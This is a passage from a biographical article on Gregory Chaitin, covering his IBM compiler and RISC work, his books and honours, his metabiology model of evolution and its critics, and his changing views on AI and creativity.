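Briggs and colleagues, at Rice University, found a more damaging case in a 214-line Fortran routine for a standard matrix calculation. About a dozen values stayed live from the start of the routine into large loops near the end. The allocator first spilled the counters of a small early loop, because spilling them would add little running time. This freed no registers in the large loops, so it then had to spill most of the long-lived values as well. The small loop's counters were left in memory while several registers were unused.

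They repaired the method by postponing the decision to spill. When the compiler is stuck, it still removes the node that Chaitin's method would spill, but it spills the value only if no colour is available when it puts the node back. In the square, the removed corner's two neighbours get the same colour, which leaves the other colour free. With the same cost estimates, the repaired method spills only values that Chaitin's method would also spill, and often fewer of them. Briggs and colleagues report that, in IBM's own compilers, the repair cut estimated spill costs by about 20 per cent on a standard set of test programs. Hopkins gave them this figure in conversation. IBM held a patent on Chaitin's method, and Briggs noted in an online discussion, *register allocation via graph coloring*, that Rice had patented the repair.

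### From the compiler to the RS/6000

A colleague who later took over Chaitin's part of the compiler has described the code behind these papers. About a dozen people wrote the compiler, which had hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and their parts sometimes interfered with one another. One programmer reused a field reserved for another's data, thinking nobody needed it any more, and broke a third programmer's stage of the compiler.

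Chaitin kept his stage separate from the rest of the compiler by inventing a compact notation for machine instructions. It listed every result of each instruction and marked the last use of each value. At first he had to write code to translate the compiler's existing data into this notation and back. Eventually the programmer responsible for the next stage adopted the notation too, and found that it made that stage shorter and simpler.

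Chaitin then wrote the binder, which joins separately compiled pieces of code into a runnable program. His first version had thousands of lines and adapted a method from IBM's System/370 mainframes. After it was working, he realised that the task amounted to sorting the pieces by their dependencies and discarding any that the program did not need. He threw the code away and rewrote it in a couple of days. IBM's product engineers quickly adopted the new version, which became known as the TOC binder.

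The story of the binder comes only from this colleague, a friend and admirer of Chaitin's. But the 1982 paper supports the description of the notation, since its appendix presents a language with the same two features.

Chaitin also helped with the hardware that followed. Cocke believed that a RISC processor could compete with much larger machines if it carried out several instructions in each cycle. Grohoski (1990), in *Machine organization of the IBM RISC System/6000 processor*, describes writing a simulator with Cocke and Chaitin for a design called AMERICA. The simulator modelled the processor cycle by cycle to check that the design worked and show how fast it would be. IBM used the same organisation in the RS/6000, a line of workstations and servers released in 1990, which could execute up to four instructions at once. On a loop that rotates points in a drawing, AMERICA would have performed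 50 million arithmetic operations a second, but problems building the arithmetic unit held the RS/6000 to 28 million.

In 1993 IBM, Apple and Motorola introduced the PowerPC, a family of single-chip processors based on the same architecture, which Apple used in its Macintosh computers. The International Academy of the Philosophy of Science (AIPS), of which Chaitin is a member, describes him in its profile *Gregory Chaitin* as part of the small team that developed this architecture and its software. The simulator and the colouring method support that description. But the 801 was Cocke's project, and IBM's history of it, which also names George Radin, Joel Birnbaum and Frances Allen, does not name Chaitin.

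### Books for three kinds of reader

In 1985, while still working on RISC, Chaitin published a set of short programs that simulate physical laws. For example, they calculate a satellite's orbit according to Newton and then according to Einstein. He meant them to accompany *The Evolution of Physics*, by Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld. He also wanted a feel for how complex the laws of physics are, measured by program size.

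The invitation from Cambridge the next year ended his engineering work on RISC. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (1987) opened the publisher's series of tracts in theoretical computer science. Chaitin had planned only to collect old results, but he found new ones, including the equation whose solutions encode the bits of Ω. The book, which is for specialists, also proves that four definitions of a random infinite sequence are equivalent. Two are his own and use program size. The other two, by Per Martin-Löf and Robert Solovay, use probability.

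He next set out to turn the theory into programs that readers could run. He had been writing versions of LISP since 1970, when he picked up a manual for the language in Brazil. In 1995 he worked out how to use it to build a universal machine that an ordinary computer could simulate. Thirty years after he began, he could finally run his programs and measure their size in bits. *The Limits of Mathematics* (1998), *The Unknowable* (1999) and *Exploring Randomness* (2001), all published by Springer, come with the software. Raatikainen's critical 2001 review covered the last two.

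Chaitin also wrote for people with no training in the subject. *Conversations with a Mathematician* (2002) collects his lectures and interviews. In *Learning to love uncertainty* (Times Higher Education, 2002), the computer scientist Tony Hoare found Chaitin's enjoyment infectious and the ideas engagingly explained, though with a lot of repetition. He recommended the book for a teenager who already owned "some more coherently written books" on mathematics and science.

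Hoare's summary of Ω, however, is overstated. He wrote that no program can print even one of its digits and that nobody could prove what the 17th digit is, but the values of 63 of its bits have been proven.

*Meta Math!* (2005) is a popular account of the whole theory and sets out what Chaitin calls his *système du monde*, or general view of the world. Following the French mathematician Émile Borel, he questions whether most real numbers exist. Real numbers include every endless decimal, and there are too many of them for each to have its own program. Most are therefore uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate their digits, but one can accept this and still hold that they exist. His later book *Proving Darwin* applies the theory of programs to evolution.

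### Honours

The University of Maine gave Chaitin an honorary doctorate in 1995. He became a visiting professor at the University of Auckland in 2000, and AIPS made him a corresponding member in 2004 and a full member in 2006.

His title at the University of Buenos Aires, which dates from 2002, is also honorary. He holds it for life, but it is not a teaching post. He had taught there around 1973, giving courses on LISP and on computability and metamathematics, the mathematical study of what axioms can prove.

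In 2007, the year Chaitin turned sixty, Wolfram Research awarded him a Leibniz medal for discovering Ω, and Cristian Calude edited a volume of essays in his honour, *Randomness and Complexity, from Leibniz to Chaitin*. An online video about Chaitin dates the medal to 2012, an error he corrects in *Philosophical Mathematics*. The National University of Córdoba, the oldest in Argentina, gave him an honorary doctorate in philosophy in 2009, and a second volume in his honour, *Unravelling Complexity*, appeared in 2020.

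## Rio de Janeiro, metabiology and views on artificial intelligence

In August 2009, Chaitin taught a three-week course at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, in its programme on epistemology and the history of science and technology. He later became a professor there. The year he started is uncertain. A paper from September 2010 still lists IBM as his affiliation, but Penguin Random House, the publisher of his book *Proving Darwin* (2012), states that he did the research for the book at the university.

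It is also unclear whether he still holds the post. An undated note in the review *Inference* calls him "currently a professor" in Rio, while another biography puts the post in the past but gives no end date.

From August 2023 to June 2024 he was a resident researcher at the Institute for Advanced Studies of Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (IAS UM6P) in Benguerir, Morocco. His wife, the philosopher of science Virginia Chaitin, was in residence with him. He had lectured at the university in February 2023, and *Complexity in Metamathematics, Friend or Foe?* (Aboulazm, 2023) summarises the talk and the discussion that followed with Stephen Wolfram and others. His IAS UM6P profile, *Prof. Gregory Chaitin*, gives the Rio university as his affiliation during the residency and lists him as an alumnus of the institute. If he still has an academic post besides the honorary one in Buenos Aires,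 it is probably the one in Rio.

### Programs that evolve

Chaitin's main project in these years was metabiology, a mathematical model of evolution. He had long been disturbed that Darwin's theory had inspired no fundamental mathematical theory. The evolution of DNA is too messy for proofs, so he started from von Neumann's 1948 suggestion that living things and computers both depend on software. Chaitin replaced DNA with computer programs and studied how they change under random mutations. *Proving Darwin* presents the idea to general readers, and *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) gives the mathematics.

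In the main version, the organism is a single self-delimiting program that outputs a whole number. The bigger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. A mutation of n bits has probability 2^−n, the same rule used in defining Ω. If the new organism's number is bigger, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays and the next mutation is tried.

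Chaitin chose large numbers as the goal because naming them can take unlimited ingenuity. BB(N), a version of the Busy Beaver function, is the largest number that any program of up to N bits can output. It grows faster than any computable function. From a number as large as BB(N), one can work out roughly the first N bits of Ω. Chaitin therefore says that an organism that reaches BB(N) has achieved N bits of creativity.

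### Search, design and chance

How quickly the organism gets there depends on how the mutations are chosen. The slowest method is exhaustive search. Some mutation of about N bits replaces the whole organism with a program that outputs BB(N). Such a mutation comes up about once in 2^N tries, so each further bit of creativity doubles the time needed. Life can't have evolved this way, because the human genome has about three billion bases, each of four possible kinds, and in four billion years evolution can have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

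At the other extreme, Chaitin picks the mutations himself, which he calls intelligent design. He again uses the running total that climbs towards Ω, this time taking the halting programs in a fixed order from a list. The organism's number sets how far down the list to go, so a bigger number gives a total closer to Ω. The mutation M_k calculates the organism's current total, adds 2^−k to get a target, and outputs a new organism that goes down the list until the total reaches the target. If the target is below Ω, the new organism halts with a bigger number and replaces the old one. If it is above Ω, the new organism never halts and the mutation fails.

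The toy machine whose Ω is 5/8, or .101 in binary, shows how this works. Its two halting programs are 0 and 110. The total starts at zero. M₁ adds 1/2 and succeeds. M₂ would raise the total to 3/4, which is more than 5/8, so it fails. M₃ adds 1/8 and succeeds. Success, failure and success correspond to the bits 1, 0 and 1. In the same way, about N mutations in the right order are enough to find N bits of a real Ω.

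Chaitin's main theorem is that random mutations are not much slower. A program for M_k needs little more than the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits, so M_k comes up roughly once in every k tries. The expected wait for M₁ through M_N in order is therefore about 1 + 2 + … + N, which grows like N². The extra bits that make each program self-delimiting raise Chaitin's bound to N²(log N)^(1+ε), where ε is a small positive number. Mutations that arrive in the wrong order do no harm, since a success can only bring the total closer to Ω, and every mutation will eventually come up again.

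| Method | Mutations needed to reach BB(N) | For N = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exhaustive search | about 2^N | about 10³⁰ |
| Mutations that Chaitin chooses | about N | about 100 |
| Cumulative evolution at random | about N² | about 10,000 |

The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how quickly the time needed by each of the three methods grows. Chaitin left open whether random evolution might be as fast as design, because N² is only an upper limit on the time evolution needs.

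In Chaitin's earlier papers on metabiology, a mutation could only change, insert or delete neighbouring bits. With this restriction, he could prove the results for exhaustive search and for design, but not that random evolution builds on its own progress. He proved that by allowing any program to be a mutation. In *An Algorithmic God*, Chaitin (2015) concedes that such mutations are very different from those of molecular biology, but suggests that they might explain sudden jumps in evolution. One example is the change from single-celled to many-celled life, which he had earlier compared to turning a main program into a subroutine.

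He also wanted to show that evolution produces hierarchy, as it does in living things. In the main model, the evolving part of the program is only a row of bits with no visible structure, so he designed a second model with a weaker programming language, in which programs use loops to repeat instructions. One loop is enough to double a number x. A loop inside another can calculate 2^x, and a third level gives a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. Fitness in this model depends on how fast the output grows with x, and Chaitin proved that the loops nest ever more deeply.

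This result is less impressive than it sounds because the proof relies on a mutation that measures how deeply the organism's loops are nested and then writes a new program one level deeper. The organism contributes only its nesting depth. Chaitin noticed this imbalance himself and wrote that it would be "bad form for a proof to overemphasize the mutations".

### An oracle and a solitary organism

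Both a mutation and the program it produces may run forever. The model has to reject any that do, which requires solving the halting problem. For this, Chaitin assumes an oracle, Turing's term for an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. In the 2010 paper, he calls the oracle's use on mutations "questionable" and traces the organism's inspiration to the oracle.

Reliance on an oracle is the most serious weakness of metabiology. No program could keep up with BB(N) unaided, and in Chaitin's proof each bit of Ω comes from the oracle's verdict on whether a new organism halts. The theorem therefore shows how fast random mutations can extract information from an oracle, but not that a process without one could create that information. A time limit could not replace the oracle, even though organisms in nature die if they take too long to develop, because it would also eliminate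 slow programs that would eventually have output an enormous number.

The model also has no environment and only one organism at a time, so there are no competitors, predators or mates. In *Philosophical Mathematics*, Chaitin defends this by citing the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen principle, which he takes to mean that evolution is driven from within. But under that principle, a species has to keep evolving because the species around it are evolving too, and Chaitin's model has no other species.

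Winston Ewert, William Dembski and Robert Marks attacked the model from the standpoint of intelligent design, the belief that life had a designer, in "Active Information in Metabiology", published in the journal *BIO-Complexity*. According to Evolution News and Views' *BIO-Complexity Paper* (2014), they found that metabiology produces creative results only through "active information", meaning information that an intelligent agent has put into the search. They are right that the model's success depends on what Chaitin built into it, but that is a defect of one model, not evidence that living things needed a designer.

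The dispute has not been hostile. Mind Matters' *Gregory Chaitin’s New Books About Math Make It Actual Fun* includes a photograph of the Chaitins with Ewert and Marks, and reports that Chaitin reads the site regularly and has endorsed books by its contributors.

In 2010 Chaitin wrote that his work on metabiology was "at best" a sketch of where a mathematical theory of evolution might go, which describes it better than the title of his book *Proving Darwin* does.

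### Metabiology after Chaitin

Felipe Abrahão, a student of Chaitin's in Rio, completed a doctoral thesis on metabiology at the Federal University in 2015. *The "paradox" of computability* (2016), which cites the thesis, concerns a relative version of the Busy Beaver function that is computable. This version is directly relevant to the oracle problem because Chaitin measures evolution with a function that no program can compute.

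Another line of work treats the oracle as unavoidable. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) formally defines open-ended evolution, in which new adaptations never run out, and shows that Chaitin's model meets the definition. Under this definition, no system whose behaviour is computable and decidable can evolve without end. One could take this as a defence of Chaitin's oracle, but if the physical world is computable, it also implies that life on Earth is not open-ended in this sense, so the definition may be too strict.

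Hector Zenil, whose doctoral committee included Chaitin, has looked for practical uses of related ideas. Experiments in this area use simulations instead of Chaitin's proofs. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) applied Chaitin's kind of mutation to artificial and biological examples. According to *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), such mutations sped up adaptation compared with uniformly random single-point changes, and may help explain modular structure, bursts of diversity and mass extinctions.

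The speed-up is expected when the goal has structure, because short mutation programs tend to produce structured results. There would be no speed-up for a goal with no pattern. The experiments therefore don't show whether real mutations favour simple results in this way, which is the most important question for biology. The 2017 paper describes itself as a first step. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution’s Speed* (2018) describes a related project in which researchers mutate models of gene and protein networks and estimate how the networks' program-size complexity changes, hoping to learn which parts of a network matter most.

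By 2023 Chaitin had stopped working on metabiology. He wrote that he would have liked to continue if he were a little younger, and said that Virginia Chaitin and Abrahão were carrying it on. By then Zenil had founded Oxford Immune Algorithmics, a company that Abrahão was about to join.

### Late writings

Metabiology changed how Chaitin thought about his earlier theorems. In 2015 he wrote that incompleteness means mathematics is creative, an idea he credited to the logician Emil Post, and that it could connect pure mathematics with biology. By 2023 he was describing mathematics as more biological than biology, because a genome is huge but finite, while no finite set of axioms contains all the information in Ω.

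He also moved further towards idealism, the view that mind or information is more fundamental than matter. The theme of his short book *Building the World out of Information and Computation* (2021) is that the world is an algorithm and God is a programmer. *A Life in Mathematics* (Chaitin, 2021) looks back over his career, with photographs.

*Philosophical Mathematics*, dated December 2023, is a short illustrated history from Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets to metabiology. Chaitin wrote it for the residency in Morocco and dedicated it to his two young children, among others. Near the end, he suggests that matter may be a by-product of mind and information. He argues mainly that physics has been moving away from materialism since Newton, whose gravity acts at a distance. He says the central equation of quantum mechanics describes our knowledge of an electron, not the electron itself.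 This is one of several interpretations, and many physicists think the equation describes something real.

The same chapter contains a sympathetic account of Randell Mills, an inventor who claims that the electron in a hydrogen atom can orbit closer to the nucleus than quantum mechanics permits. Mills calls such atoms hydrinos, identifies them with dark matter, and has built prototype devices that he promotes as a source of energy. Chaitin writes that there is substantial published experimental evidence for hydrinos, but he leaves considerable room for scepticism about the theory. He should have been sceptical of the evidence too, because quantum mechanics rules out any state of hydrogen below the ground state, and its account of the hydrogen atom is among the most precisely tested in physics.

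The residency also led to a series of filmed conversations with Raphaël Liogier, a philosopher and sociologist who was the institute's scientific director. The conversations, which are on YouTube, cover infinity, incompleteness, beauty and consciousness. IAS UM6P's *The Infinite Dialogue* announces a book of the same name from the university's press. The book was still in progress in August 2026, and no other new work by Chaitin from 2025 or 2026 is known.

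### Creativity and machines

Most of Chaitin's known remarks on artificial intelligence come from his 2021 interviews with Mind Matters and from *Philosophical Mathematics*. Robert Marks, a critic of Chaitin's work on metabiology, conducted the interviews. Marks directs the centre that publishes Mind Matters, which argues that people can do some things that machines will never be able to do.

Chaitin largely agreed. He told Mind Matters that machines might replace people at uninteresting tasks, but that "human beings will always be better at creativity, at doing art." He compared computers to steam shovels, which can lift more than people can but don't make people worthless. He considered WolframAlpha, Wolfram's system for answering factual and mathematical questions, a genuine AI but not a creative one, because engineers had made all the improvements to it. He said that software could check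 proofs, but that computers were "not doing wonderful new mathematics." He mentioned Elon Musk's worry that AI will get out of control, but didn't say whether he shared it.

He gave his reasons in another of the interviews, in Mind Matters' *Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable*. He said that creativity is what we don't know how to do, and that once someone writes a program for a task, it becomes mechanical and the frontier of creativity moves a little further on. He thought a mathematical theory of creativity was still possible, just as one can prove that most numbers are random without being able to produce an example that is certain to be random. He also recalled asking the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that human thought is not computable, whether this was because people have a divine spark. Penrose was slightly annoyed and answered "Not at all".

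Two years later Chaitin was much less sure that people would stay ahead. The last chapter of *Philosophical Mathematics* begins by distinguishing algorithms that people write in programming languages from those embodied in neural networks, and calls the shift to neural networks momentous. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, used to say that humans are a carbon-based form of life building a silicon-based one to replace them. Chaitin writes that the success of neural networks has made this "a real possibility". He also mentions a gentler outcome, in which a fast connection between brains and computers leads to symbiosis. He doesn't choose between the two, or say how likely replacement is or whether it would mean human extinction. No later statement of his on the subject is known.

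The chapter also discusses whether people could understand what a superintelligence discovered. Chaitin likens the problem to lecturing an ant on Goethe's *Faust*. He also gives Virginia Chaitin's comparison to a mind with a weaker oracle trying to follow the thoughts of a mind with a stronger one. This second comparison is loose, because a neural network running on a computer is a program and has no oracle.

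Chaitin's theorems do not support the claim he made in 2021. They limit what anyone can prove from a fixed set of axioms, and the limit is the same for a mathematician and a computer. People can adopt new axioms, as Chaitin recommends, but a machine can also do this in response to experiments or advice. The theorems would separate people from machines only if human thought were not computable, as Penrose believes, and they do not show that it is uncomputable. The argument that a programmed task is no longer creative defines creativity to exclude anything a program does. By that definition, people would not be creative either if the brain turned out to run an algorithm.

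His observation about mathematics was reasonable in 2021 but is now out of date. In November 2026 an AI research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider reported in "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (November 2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson, who had posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, wrote in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it. The system solved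 a problem that people had posed, whereas Cantor invented a new field, so a narrower version of Chaitin's claim could still be true.
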